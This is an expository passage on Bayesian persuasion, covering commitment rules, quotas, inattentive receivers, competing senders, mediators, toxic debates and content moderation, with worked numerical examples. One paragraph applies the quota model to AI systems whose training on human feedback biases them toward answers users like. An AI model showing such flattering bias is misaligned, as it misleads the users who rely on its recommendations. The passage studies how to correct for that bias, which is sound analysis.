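To find her payoff under the linear rule with p = 1/2, let a and b be her posteriors that A's and B's products are high. The tests are independent, so μ(HH) = ab and μ(HL) = a(1 − b), and she buys from A with probability

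ab/2 + a(1 − b) = a(1 − b/2).

Buying from A gives her an expected payoff of 2a − 1. Her average payoff from A is therefore the average of a(2a − 1) multiplied by the average of 1 − b/2. The first is (0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.9)/2 = 0.405 and the second is 0.75, so she gets about 0.304 from A. She gets the same from B, for a total of about 0.61.

A less demanding promise might be to buy any product that is at least 90% likely to be high, again tossing a coin if two qualify. The table compares the rules. The linear rule's column assumes the sellers reveal everything, although they don't have to. The last column shows what she would get if she had all the evidence and could use it freely.

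| Accuracy of the best test | Certainty rule | 90% rule | Linear rule | Free use of all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Under the 90% rule, sellers with better tests blur the results until a pass means exactly 90%, so the receiver loses a little of her payoff. If the best test falls just short of 90%, she loses all of it. Under the linear rule, her payoff is 0.75 × (2t − 1)² when the test is right with probability t, with no sudden drop.

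A small change to the linear rule removes the sellers' indifference. Suppose the buyer multiplies each seller's chance of a sale by her posterior that his product is high, and buys nothing with the probability this frees up. The general conditions that Teja and colleagues set for such rules allow this, because it never raises a seller's chance and leaves it unchanged when she is certain of his quality. A's overall chance is then the average of a² times the average of 1 − b/2. The average of a² is 0.25 if he reveals nothing, about 0.45 if he reveals a 95% test, and 0.5 if he proves his quality every time. Anything he reveals raises this average, so he strictly prefers to reveal all he can, whatever B does. With the tests in the table, the buyer's payoff is the same as in the linear column, but it no longer depends on indifferent sellers choosing to reveal what they can.

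Under all these rules, the buyer sometimes has to act against her posterior. With 95% tests, the certainty rule makes her refuse products that are very probably good. Under the linear rule, when both products fail their tests, she still buys one of them almost 10% of the time. The modified rule cuts that to 0.5%, but she buys neither product in about 5% of the cases in which both pass. She will be tempted to break her promise in each of these cases. If the sellers expect her to break it, they will exaggerate, as they do under the obvious rule.

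### A limit on how often the receiver can act

A receiver may not need to promise anything if circumstances already restrict her. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) opens with a hiring committee that asks a professor to compare two of his graduates. He insists that both are great and that the committee should interview both. When he hears that it can interview only one, he admits that one of them, Carol, is a bit stronger.

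In their model, the sender can commit, and the receiver wants her action to match the state but can't take a certain action more than a given share of the time. The sender may want the same action in every state, but he would rather any action she takes matched the state. The professor, for instance, wants both students to get interviews, but if only one does, he prefers it to be the better one. Su and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, a tighter limit never makes the receiver worse off, provided it still lets her match the state every time if she knew it.

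In the trial example, suppose the judge can convict at most 45% of defendants and the prosecutor slightly prefers convicting the guilty. He can no longer get 60% convicted, so his investigation reports "guilty" for the 30% of defendants who are guilty and only another 15% who are innocent. The judge is then right 85% of the time instead of 70%, and with a limit of 30% she would always be right.

The prosecutor's slight preference matters because, if he cared only about the number of convictions, he could keep his old investigation and let the judge convict a random three quarters of the defendants it implicates. He would still get a 45% conviction rate, but the judge would be right only 70% of the time. The theorem covers this case by assuming that an indifferent sender picks the policy that is best for the receiver.

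With three states, a limit can hurt the receiver. Su and colleagues give an example with equally likely states, in which the receiver's payoff comes first and the sender's second:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 10 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |

Without a limit, the sender recommends action 1 in states 1 and 2 and action 3 in state 3, and the receiver gets 3. Now suppose she can take action 1 at most half of the time. The sender can then recommend it in only half of the state 2 cases. He combines the other half with half of the state 3 cases and recommends action 2 for both. The receiver gains 1 in each of these state 2 cases, because action 2 is right for them, but loses 2 in each of these state 3 cases. Her payoff falls to 17/6, or about 2.83.

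In this example the trouble comes from limiting only one action. If the receiver could take each of the three actions no more than a third of the time, she would have to take each exactly a third of the time. The sender's average payoff from revealing the state would then be 13/3, and no other way of matching actions to states within these limits would give him more than 4. He would therefore reveal the state, and she would get her highest possible payoff, 10/3.

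If limits help, a receiver has a reason to invent one. For example, the committee could claim to have one interview slot when it has three. Su and colleagues assume that everybody knows the true limit, and note that the problem becomes much harder if only the receiver knows it. A professor who has heard the claim before may well doubt it and go back to calling both students great.

### Quotas when the receiver doesn't know what evidence exists

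A receiver sets a quota when she fixes in advance how often she will take each action. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, show that quotas are particularly useful when she doesn't know what the sender wants or what evidence he can produce.

They consider a chief executive who must decide how many people to dismiss in a division, relying on evaluations that the division's manager designs. The manager cares about both the firm and the size of his division. He may want it large for the status or small for an easy life. The chief executive doesn't know which he wants, or how good an evaluation he could carry out.

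If she knew what the best available evaluation was, she could demand it and threaten him with the division size he liked least if he produced anything else. Bergemann and colleagues call this "shoot-the-agent". It fails badly if she demands an evaluation that doesn't exist, because she then has to punish the manager whatever he does.

Suppose instead that she commits to dismissing 10% of the division whatever the evaluations show, and uses them only to choose whom. His payoff is the sum of hers and a bias that depends only on her action. If she takes action a with fixed probability q(a), and v(a) is his bias towards it, then his expected payoff is

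her expected payoff + Σ q(a)v(a).

The second term is the same for every evaluation he might choose, so he chooses the one that is best for her, whatever the size or direction of his bias. The linear rule for the two sellers worked similarly because it also fixed each seller's average chance of a sale.

The drawback is that the quota may not suit the evidence. Suppose a buyer faces one seller, whose product is equally likely to be good or bad. As before, she gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one. The seller cares about her payoff as well as about making a sale. By symmetry, her best quota is to buy half the time. If he can prove the quality, she gets 0.5, as much as if she knew it herself. If he only has a test that is 95% accurate, she gets 0.45, and the quota again does no harm.

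In the worst case, the seller can prove quality for only about 29% of all products, and each of the rest has about a 29% chance of being good. The buyer would like to buy only the proven ones, but the quota makes her buy another 21% without proof, which lowers her payoff by about 0.086. If she made no promise, a seller with a strong bias towards selling might reveal nothing when he could have proved everything, which would lower her payoff by 0.5. The certainty rule can lower it by almost as much when the evidence is nearly perfect but never conclusive.

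Bergemann and colleagues prove that some quota always minimises this worst-case loss, even among rules that let the sender report his bias and the evidence he has. If a rule made the share of each action depend on the evidence, a sender with a strong enough bias would choose worse evidence to get the shares he preferred. But a receiver who cares only about her lowest possible payoff should set a more extreme quota. If the sender may have no evidence at all, she should ignore him and always take the action that is best on her prior.

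Bergemann and colleagues also apply the model to people who rely on AI systems. Training on human feedback can bias a system towards answers that users like, and a user may not know how strong the bias is or which sources the system has consulted. A user could decide in advance, for example, to approve 5% of flagged transactions and let the system rank them. This corrects for a system that recommends approval too often, but not for one whose bias depends on the facts of the case.

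If the sender's bias can vary with the state in any way, the best quota is the one that suits the least informative evidence he might have. The same is true if the sender doesn't care about the receiver's payoff and breaks ties against her. For example, a seller who wants only to make a sale gets the same payoff from every test under a quota, so he has no reason to avoid a useless one.

Quotas could also improve on the linear rule for two sellers. With 95% tests, the buyer could promise to buy from each seller three eighths of the time and to buy nothing a quarter of the time. She would then buy whichever product passed its test, toss a coin if both passed, and buy nothing if both failed. This makes the best use of the evidence and raises her payoff from 0.61 to 0.68. She would have to see the sellers' policies as well as their results, because meeting a quota requires knowing how often each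 result occurs. Each seller would again be indifferent about what he revealed, but even a slight concern for the buyer's payoff would give him a reason to reveal everything when his rival does.

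## Reading only part of what the senders offer

A receiver who makes no commitment can still garble the senders' signals by reading only part of them. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2020) give the example of a doctor who must choose between two drugs. Each manufacturer decides how much of its trial evidence to publish, and the doctor can study the full articles or just glance at the summaries. They cite an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice.

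The companies decide what to publish knowing that she will skim, and this can lead them to publish more.

### Two companies and a busy doctor

In the model, each drug is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. Each is good with prior probability μ, independently of the other. Each company commits to an experiment on its own drug and wants only to have that drug prescribed. The doctor looks at one company's evidence first and then decides whether to look at the other's. She may garble any evidence she looks at. Reaching a posterior of x takes effort k(x − μ)², which grows as x moves away from the prior. Her payoff is the quality of the drug she prescribes minus this effort. She can also prescribe a drug whose evidence she hasn't looked at.

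Suppose that the prior is 1/2 and both companies disclose everything. If she reads about only one drug and stops at a posterior of 1/2 + d or 1/2 − d, she prescribes that drug after good news and the other one after bad news. The average quality is then

½(½ + d) + ½ × ½ = ½ + d/2.

Her reading costs kd², so her payoff is ½ + d/2 − kd². This is highest at d = 1/(4k), where it equals

½ + 1/(16k).

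Since d can't exceed 1/2, the formula holds only when k is at least 1/2. Jain and Whitmeyer show that when k is above 1/2, reading about both drugs can't give her more. With k = 1, for example, she stops at 1/4 or 3/4 and gets 0.5625.

She can rely on one company's evidence because information about one drug partly replaces information about the other. *Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021), a later version of the paper, gives the example of a consumer who is already 95% sure that one product is good. Further reading about its rival could raise her chance of getting a good product by at most 5 percentage points, and only if she read enough to be more than 95% sure that the rival is good.

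This gives the companies no reason to withhold information. If company A publishes nothing, the doctor reads about B's drug instead and is no worse off. She still prescribes A's drug half the time, so A doesn't benefit.

Publishing a little evidence doesn't help A. Suppose k = 1 and A's evidence can move the receiver's posterior for A's drug only to 0.4 or 0.6. If she reads it and reaches 0.6, she then reads B's evidence until her posterior for B's drug is 0.35 or 0.85, and she switches to B 30% of the time. If she reaches 0.4, she switches 70% of the time. A's chance of being chosen is still one half, and the receiver's payoff is still 0.5625.

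Full disclosure by both companies is an equilibrium whenever k is above 1/2 and the prior lies between 1/(4k) and 1 − 1/(4k). With k = 1, this range corresponds to between a quarter and three quarters of drugs being good. If fewer than a quarter are good, mildly good news about the first drug leads her to read about the second as well. The second company can then gain by limiting how good its news can get, because she has no unused evidence elsewhere to use instead.

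The result holds whether or not she sees what the companies will disclose before she visits them. The drugs don't need equal priors either. For example, the result still holds with k = 1 and priors of 0.4 and 0.6. But there is also an equilibrium in which both companies publish nothing. She then has no reason to look at either, so she wouldn't notice if one started publishing.

### Why it takes both a rival and a cost

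Suppose she can learn from only one company, her standard treatment is worth 0.5, the new drug has a prior of 0.4, and k = 1. If the company disclosed everything, she would stop reading at a belief of 0.25 or 0.75, prescribe the new drug 30% of the time and get a payoff of 0.5225. The company does better by keeping her belief from rising above 0.6. She then stops at about 0.28 or at 0.6, prescribes the drug 37% of the time and gets 0.5135. Jain and Whitmeyer cite a result by Dong Wei that a single sender always withholds some of what such a receiver would want to read.

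Her inattention still helps her a little here. If reading took no effort, the company would raise her belief only to 0.5, where she is just willing to prescribe, and her payoff would be 0.5. When reading takes effort, she won't read evidence that can only leave her indifferent, so the company has to offer something stronger. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) reports the same pattern for small attention costs, with a single sender disclosing more as the cost rises.

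With two companies and free reading, full disclosure breaks down for another reason. Suppose again that the prior is 1/2 and both companies disclose everything. Company A can instead leave her slightly unsure whenever its drug is bad. If both drugs are bad, she then picks A's, because she knows that B's is bad and A's might be good. This raises A's chance of being chosen from 1/2 to almost 5/8. Even a small reading cost stops this from working, because if she is nearly sure that A's drug is bad, she prescribes B's without reading about it.

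*Grading Standards and Education Quality* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) studies this kind of competition without attention costs. At a prior of 1/2, each sender chooses an experiment under which the receiver's posterior is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A sender whose evidence produces a posterior of x then beats his rival with probability x, so his overall chance of winning is 1/2 whatever he discloses. The random rule of Teja and colleagues also fixed a sender's chance of winning regardless of what he disclosed, but here the receiver picks the better prospect.

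### More disclosure without a higher payoff

In that equilibrium, the receiver's payoff is the higher of two numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, which averages 2/3. With full information she would average 3/4, because she would fail to get a good option only when both were bad. When attention takes her no effort, the senders respond by withholding evidence that would raise her average payoff by 1/12.

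Costly attention does not necessarily make her better off. At a prior of 1/2, Jain and Whitmeyer's condition for full disclosure is that k exceeds 1/2. Her payoff of ½ + 1/(16k) is then below 5/8, which is less than the 2/3 she got when the companies held some information back.

| | Average quality of her choice | Cost of reading | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reading, companies disclose everything | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
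| Free reading, companies hold back | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| k = 0.6, full disclosure | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| k = 1, full disclosure | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| k = 2, full disclosure | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

Her patients may disagree, since they don't do the reading. The average quality of the drug is ½ + 1/(8k), which is above 2/3 when k is between 1/2 and 3/4. In that range the patients gain from the companies' extra disclosure, but for the doctor the effort outweighs the benefit.

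When k is at least 1, the extra disclosure makes no difference even to the patients. Jain and Whitmeyer show that there is also an equilibrium in which the companies offer the same evidence as when reading was free. The doctor would garble that evidence into the same posteriors she would choose under full disclosure.

A flat fee for each visit works better for her. Hulko and Whitmeyer (2018), in *Information Provision in a Sequential Search Setting*, suppose that a shopper pays c to visit a seller, learns whatever the seller reveals at no further cost, and must visit a seller before buying from him. The sellers announce beforehand how informative a visit will be. Each wants her to visit him first, because she may buy before visiting another. If both withheld information, either could reveal slightly more and be visited first. With two sellers and a prior of at least 1/2, full disclosure is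 the only symmetric equilibrium.

At a prior of 1/2, she always makes one visit and makes another half the time, so her payoff is 3/4 − 3c/2. This is more than 2/3 if c is below 1/18. The fee changes where she goes first and takes little from her payoff, whereas the attention cost rises with everything she learns. Hulko and Whitmeyer suggest that a website that shows all sellers' information at once may therefore leave shoppers worse off.

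More rivals also reduce the need for such friction. Au and Kawai's *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) shows that each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, although they disclose everything only in the limit. In *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025) work out how much the receiver can lose. In one example, each of N candidates is worth 1 with probability 1/N and otherwise worth nothing. When N is large, the receiver gets almost nothing by choosing blindly, about 0.63 with full information, and about 0.5 under competition.

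Banerjee and colleagues prove that the receiver always gets at least a quarter of the full-information payoff when the candidates are identical and care only about being chosen. When the candidates differ in quality and in how much they value selection, the guaranteed share is only about 1/22. This weaker guarantee also requires that no candidate can harm her, and without that condition there is no guarantee at all.

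Vaguer evidence can also give senders more reason to improve what they offer, a benefit that these figures leave out. In Boleslavsky and Cotton's grading paper, schools choose both how much to invest in teaching and how much their grades reveal. When grades reveal less, employers rely more on a school's reputation, so the school gains more from good teaching. Suppose two schools each send one graduate to an employer who hires the better prospect, and 45% of each school's graduates are able. If one school raises its share to 50%, its graduate's chance of getting the job rises to 52.5% when grades reveal everything, but to 55% when both schools choose their grading strategically.

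The employer gains if the schools respond strongly enough. If grades are fully revealing and 40% of graduates are able, she hires an able one 64% of the time. With strategic grading, she does equally well once 48% of graduates are able.

### Consulting only one expert

So far the receiver could turn to a second sender if the first disappointed her. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who can hear from only one. The senders commit to their policies, and she compares these before choosing whose message to see. They prove that even with only two senders, she learns enough in every equilibrium to take her best action every time.

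In their example, a government policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each of two experts is independently unbiased with a small probability ε, and otherwise wants the policy whatever its effects. An expert learns whether he is biased only after committing himself. Everyone gets 1 if the policymaker takes the action they prefer and 0 if not.

A single expert with no rival would recommend the policy whenever he was biased and tell the truth otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the policymaker would then be right 55% of the time.

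Suppose two experts both offer this policy and she picks one at random. An expert gets 1 if she picks him. If she picks his rival, he expects only 0.91, because the rival's recommendation doesn't depend on whether *he* is biased. So he wants her to pick him, and he can make sure she does by telling the truth slightly more often than his rival. The rival then has the same reason to go further. This stops only when both tell her the whole truth. She is then always right, and each expert gets 0.55.

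If she listened to both experts instead, there would be an equilibrium without this race, in which each follows the policy he would have chosen alone. In that equilibrium, she keeps the status quo if either expert advises it, and she is right only about 60% of the time. Hearing less advice therefore raises her payoff from about 0.60 to 1.

The proof for other cases works the same way. If the policy the receiver is about to pick isn't fully informative, another sender can copy it, which leaves them both as well off as before. He then reveals more information, but only when he also wants her to take the action that is best for her. Both prefer the new policy, so she switches to him.

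This requires some chance that any other sender agrees with the receiver, even when we know what she and one sender want. Each sender must also know the receiver's best action and his own preferences, though he needn't know his rival's. Gradwohl and colleagues also assume that everyone has a single best action in each state, but only to simplify the proof. The first condition fails if both experts are certain to be biased. They can then both recommend the policy every time, and the receiver is right half the time.

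In theory any positive ε is enough, but a tiny one seems unreliable in practice. With ε = 0.01, an expert gains only 0.01 when she picks him over his rival, so even a slight cost of preparing better evidence could stop the experts from competing. She must also notice small differences between the policies they offer, and the experts must be unable to go back on those policies.

Experts who compete to be consulted can be worse off if they are able to commit. Gradwohl and colleagues describe two lobbyists advising a regulator on e-cigarettes, each with his own reason for wanting restrictions. If both can commit but she can consult only one, each gets a payoff of 0.4. Without commitment, neither could credibly tell her anything, and each would get 0.5. A lobbyist with no rival could use commitment to get 0.9.

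### When chance picks the message

The receiver gains here because she chooses which expert to hear, not because she hears only one message. Martínez-Roa, in *Bayesian Persuasion in the Digital Age*, studies a receiver who knows every sender's policy but sees one sender's message at random, as a user might on a social media platform. A sender can't win her attention by being more informative, and she may not know whose message she has seen. Each sender therefore chooses his policy to adjust how closely the messages as a whole match the truth, given what the others are sending. He may disclose more or less than he would if she knew which sender the message came from.

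In *Babel*, Kwiek (2025) analyses a similar model in which a voter can't tell which political group sent a message. The effect can go either way. Suppose the voter thinks a politician is corrupt with probability 0.3 and will remove him if that probability reaches 0.5. An opponent acting alone would follow the prosecutor's strategy, accusing every corrupt politician and 3/7 of the honest ones.

Suppose that 20% of the messages come from someone who makes accusations regardless of the facts. The opponent can make an accusation as credible as before by accusing only 2/7 of the honest politicians. He discloses more, but the voter is exactly as well informed as before. If the baseless accusations make up more than 3/7 of all messages, even complete honesty from the opponent can't raise her belief that an accused politician is corrupt to 0.5. She then never removes anyone, so a supporter of a corrupt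 politician could protect him by flooding the debate with accusations against him.

Kwiek's equilibria also depend on what the groups want. If both oppose the politician but one wants the voter to learn more than the other, they counteract each other until one sends only noise or tries to reveal everything. An informative group can keep the debate informative if it can still respond and the noisy group isn't too large. If one group supports the politician and the other opposes him, both may provide some information, but adding even a small second group reduces what the voter learns. So a debate in which both sides contribute may inform her less than one that looks lopsided.

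### A cap on how many proposals can win

A receiver may be able to read everything but act on only some of it. *Limited Capacity in Project Selection* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) considers a foundation with two applicants, each of whom designs the evidence about his own proposal and wants it funded whether or not it is good. The hiring committee with one interview slot was in a similar position, but it relied on one professor who knew both candidates, whereas here the applicants compete with each other.

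Suppose the foundation gains 0.5 from funding a good project and loses 0.5 from funding a bad one, so it is willing to fund any project that is at least 50% likely to be good. If it can fund both projects, the applicants don't compete. Each is in the same position as the prosecutor with the judge, and the foundation gains nothing from his evidence.

If the funder can fund only one of the two applicants, each has to look better than his rival as well as good enough to fund. Boleslavsky and Cotton prove that both applicants then provide more informative evidence, in Blackwell's sense, and that an applicant never provides less informative evidence when his rival's prior improves. With these payoffs, both applicants reveal everything if each has a prior of at least 2/3.

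The table applies their equilibrium to two applicants with the same prior. The middle column shows what the foundation would get if the cap didn't change the evidence.

| Prior that each project is good | No cap | Cap, same evidence | Cap, new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

At priors of 0.3 and 0.5, the foundation loses nothing directly from the cap, because it was gaining nothing from the projects it funded. At 0.7, the direct effect is −0.20 and the better evidence adds about 0.26, so the foundation is still better off with the cap. At 0.8, the better evidence adds only 0.18, which doesn't make up for losing a second project that was probably good. The two effects balance at a prior of √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

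When the priors differ, the cap always helps if the weaker proposal is no more than 50% likely to be good, however strong the other is. With the cap, the foundation could still do as well as it does without one by funding the stronger proposal and rejecting the weaker, but the new evidence sometimes shows that another choice is better.

Boleslavsky and Cotton suggest that a philanthropist might therefore do well to give a foundation less money than it could usefully spend. The applicants have to believe that the limit will hold, as with the hiring committee's single slot. When both priors are 0.7 and the applicants reveal everything, both projects are good 49% of the time, and the foundation then has to reject one of them.

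## Noise chosen by mediators, moderators and rival senders

Most of the filters so far have been chosen to help the receiver. In practice, the noise often comes from people or organizations with their own interests, such as a press office that edits a scientist's report, a platform that removes posts, or an opponent who tries to drown out a debate. Whether the receiver gains depends on what they want and how much evidence they can destroy.

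### A mediator with his own standard

Andrew Kosenko's *Mediated Persuasion* (2025) studies a sender who chooses an experiment, a mediator who can garble the result but can't add information to it, and a receiver who acts on what reaches her. The sender never gains from the mediator's presence, because he could have run the garbled experiment himself. The receiver can gain if the mediator wants her to learn more than the sender wants her to, but not everything.

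A version of the trial, not taken from Kosenko, shows how. The prior probability of guilt is again 0.3, and the judge convicts if her posterior is at least 0.5. The prosecutor's results go to a chief prosecutor, who decides what reaches the court. The chief prosecutor's payoff is 1 from a conviction if the judge's posterior is at least 0.75, −1 from a conviction on weaker evidence, because an appeal court may overturn it, and 0 from an acquittal. The judge knows how both prosecutors behave.

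The chief's preferred investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for one innocent defendant in seven. The judge's posterior after "guilty" is 0.75, she convicts 40% of defendants, and the chief's payoff is 0.4. Full revelation would give him only 0.3. So the chief wants the judge to learn more than the prosecutor wants her to learn, but not everything.

If the prosecutor runs his old investigation, all the convictions rest on weak evidence, and the chief's expected payoff is −0.6. Garbling can't raise a posterior of 0.5 to 0.75, so the chief does best to withhold the report, and the judge then acquits everyone. The prosecutor foresees this and runs the chief's favourite investigation instead. (He can't include a few weaker cases, since the chief would mix them with the "innocent" reports until the judge acquitted.) Convictions fall from 60% to 40% of defendants, and the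 judge's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. The chief passes everything on, so the judge loses no evidence to noise, and her whole gain comes from the chief's willingness to withhold a weaker report.

She could have got the same result by promising to convict only at 0.75 or above, but she would have been tempted to break the promise. The chief keeps to the higher standard because it is his own.

A mediator who only wants the judge to be right would not help her, because by Blackwell's theorem he never gains from garbling. If a report raises her posterior even slightly above 0.5, he would rather pass it on than destroy it. The prosecutor knows this and keeps his old investigation, so the judge is still right only about 70% of the time.

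In this example, the mediator's willingness to destroy weak evidence matters more than how much he would ideally reveal. If his standard is t instead of 0.75, her accuracy is 1.3 − 0.3/t, which is about 97% at t = 0.9 and would reach 100% if he destroyed everything short of proof (t = 1).

The threat also works only if the prosecutor needs the evidence. If 60% of defendants were guilty, the judge would convict them all without an investigation and be right 60% of the time. The prosecutor would not order an investigation, so the chief would have nothing to withhold.

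A mediator may also have private information. Murra-Anton and Serrano (2025), in *Mediated (anti)persuasive communication*, find that this information raises the receiver's payoff only if it is accurate enough. If the sender communicates it instead, the receiver gains nothing.

### An opponent who adds evidence or destroys it

In *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024) compare two kinds of debate in which two debaters compete for an audience's support and commit to their strategies in turn. In a constructive debate, the second debater can only add to the information the first has revealed. In a toxic debate, the second can only garble that information, and the audience sees only the garbled version.

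In both debates, the first debater picks his favorite among the outcomes that the second would leave alone. These are the outcomes where the second doesn't want to reveal more, if the debate is constructive, or garble anything, if it is toxic. In a toxic debate, the first debater might reveal extra information because he expects the second to garble some of it, as the prosecutor did. But Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk prove that the toxic debate's outcome is never more informative than the constructive one's, unless both debates give the debaters the same payoffs.

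The two can be equally informative. If the chief prosecutor could order further tests but not withhold any results, he would again ensure that every conviction met his standard, and the judge would again be right 90% of the time. With a prior of 0.6, however, the power to add evidence helps her more. He would order tests until her posterior was either 0 or 0.75, and she would be right 80% of the time instead of 60%.

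The difference is greatest when the debaters' interests are directly opposed. Suppose the second speaker is the defence lawyer. In a constructive debate, the judge learns the truth, as she did when the lawyers moved at the same time. In a toxic debate, either lawyer can ensure that she learns nothing, the first by staying silent and the second by garbling whatever the first reveals. So each gets at least what he would get if she had no information, and since one lawyer's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more. The judge is right 100% of the time in the constructive debate and 70% of the time in the toxic one.

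Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk prove this result for debaters who care about their share of public support. It holds if the value of an extra supporter to one debater is always the same multiple of the value to the other. Zero-sum preferences meet this condition, as do the preferences of risk-neutral debaters, who care only about their average support. The result doesn't depend on the prior or on who speaks first.

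When the debaters' interests are less opposed, a toxic debate still reveals nothing unless some informative outcome would make at least one debater better off and neither worse off. The chief and the prosecutor had such an outcome, because both got 0 without information and 0.4 with the chief's favourite investigation.

The paper also applies the model to political parties. If the smaller party gains more from an extra supporter than the larger one loses, toxic debates reveal nothing. If the larger party gains more than the smaller one loses, constructive debates reveal everything. The paper associates the first case with democracies and the second with authoritarian regimes, but these labels are approximate because the proofs depend only on the parties' payoffs.

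A ban on toxic arguments, which these results might seem to support, would require somebody to decide which arguments are toxic. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk call such regulation "a scary proposition in practice".

### Moderators whom the receiver may not trust

A moderator, such as a social media platform or a state censor, has more power over messages than the chief prosecutor had. *Robust Content Moderation* (Kominers and Shapiro, 2026) models a moderator who may know the truth and can block, flag or secretly alter any message, but can't control how the receiver responds.

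An outcome in this model is the probability of each action in each state. A policy is *robustly effective* if it changes the outcome and the receiver can't restore the old one by reading the moderated messages differently. Blackwell's theorem implies that a policy can be robustly effective only if it removes information about the state. Otherwise the original message is a garbling of the moderated one, so the receiver can recreate the original message's probabilities in each state and act as before.

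A censor can remove messages without removing information. If a censor deleted every "fail" report from the factory's laboratory and let every "pass" through, a manager who knew this would read silence as a "fail" and know as much as before. In an example from Kominers and Shapiro, a vaccine sceptic claims that there is no evidence of safety, whatever the evidence is. His posts contain no information about safety for the platform to remove, so blocking or flagging them can't stop his followers from refusing the vaccine.

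An accurate flag adds information, and a follower who trusted the platform would use it. But if she believes that the platform flags posts out of bias, she ignores the flags and does what the sceptic advises, as if there had been no moderation. Kominers and Shapiro prove that some set of beliefs allows the receiver to undo any policy that removes no information, under a technical condition that always holds when the number of possible messages is finite. This shows only that such distrust is possible. They also cite experiments by Martel and Rand in which even people with relatively little trust in fact-checkers believed flagged statements less.

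Senders can adapt too. Suppose a platform deletes correct instructions for building a bomb but lets incorrect ones through. A sender can post the steps in reverse order, and readers who know this can restore the correct order. Readers can also turn to another sender or platform. For moderation to be robust, there must therefore be at least one original signal whose information the receiver cannot recover from the moderated version of any signal a sender could use.

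Even thorough removal helps only if the information does more harm than good. Kominers and Shapiro ask when a moderator can rule out all payoffs below some level and still keep every higher payoff possible. This requires a better outcome that added noise could never turn into one below that level. The same condition applies when senders adapt. The payoff may be the receiver's own, since she can be wrong about what messages mean.

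Suppose a vaccine's safety score is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. A reader's payoff is the score if she gets vaccinated and 0 if she doesn't. A sender publishes the true score but calls science a scam. A reader who believes him gets vaccinated only when the score is negative, and her average payoff is −0.25. A reader who ignores his comment and uses the score gets 0.25 on average. If the platform blocks the post, both get 0 on average. Blocking therefore raises the average payoff only if he would mislead more than half of his readers.

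According to the working-paper version of *Robust Content Moderation* (2024), a moderator who instead wants to make a better outcome possible needs information that the receiver can't get from any one sender, and the receiver has to believe that he has it. The paper's timeline of platform rules fits this distinction. Most platforms have restricted personal information, copyright violations and spam since launch or soon after. Fact-checking came later, and X and Meta have since dropped it or cut it back. But fact-checking is also expensive, so the timeline isn't evidence enough that distrust was the reason.

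A filter that the receiver wants doesn't need to be robust in this sense. In the trial, the judge could undo the chief prosecutor's influence by convicting a random third of the defendants whom the new investigation clears. She would then convict all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent, as she did before. She doesn't want to do this, because her accuracy would fall back to 70%. Robustness matters when the moderator wants to prevent something that the receiver wants to do, or when the receiver doesn't trust the moderator.

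### Messages without names

Nobody needs a moderator's powers to add noise to a debate if the audience can't tell who is speaking. In Kwiek's model of the voter and the politician, let αᵢ be the probability that the one message she sees comes from group i, and let pᵢ be how often that group sends this particular message. Let xᵢ be the posterior she would have if she knew that group i had sent it. Her actual posterior is

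y = Σ λᵢxᵢ, where λᵢ = αᵢpᵢ / Σ αⱼpⱼ.

The weight λᵢ is the probability that this message came from group i. A group that constantly repeats an accusation gets a large weight in how the receiver interprets accusations, even if its own are uninformative. It can therefore destroy information that another group has provided.

Suppose the politician is equally likely to be corrupt or honest, and two groups that oppose him are equally likely to be heard. The voter removes him from office if her posterior for corruption is at least 0.6, and ends his career if it is at least 0.8. A pragmatic group only wants him out of office, while a hostile group wants to end his career. By Kwiek's results, there is an equilibrium in which the hostile group always tells the truth and the pragmatic group accuses him whatever the facts are. After an accusation, the voter's posterior is

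(0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

The politician loses office 75% of the time, but his career never ends. If the voter could see who had sent each message, the hostile group's accusations would be conclusive, and the same messages would end his career a quarter of the time. The hostile group can't make up for the noise, because it is already telling the whole truth. The pragmatic group has no reason to stop accusing him, since every accusation gets it what it wants.

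Both groups provide some information if one supports the politician and the other wants to end his career. Suppose the voter re-elects him if her posterior is at most 0.4 and ends his career if it is at least 0.6. In between, he loses the election but stays in politics, which neither group wants. This would always be the outcome if the voter received no information.

In equilibrium, the supporters call every honest politician and 80% of corrupt ones honest. The opponents accuse every corrupt politician and 80% of honest ones. When the voter can't tell the groups apart, she hears accusations against 60% of corrupt politicians and 40% of honest ones. Her posterior probability that a politician is corrupt is therefore 0.6 after an accusation and 0.4 otherwise. Each group gets its preferred outcome half the time, and the middle outcome never occurs. The voter could correctly guess whether a politician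 is corrupt 60% of the time, whereas either group on its own would have given her enough information to be right two thirds of the time.

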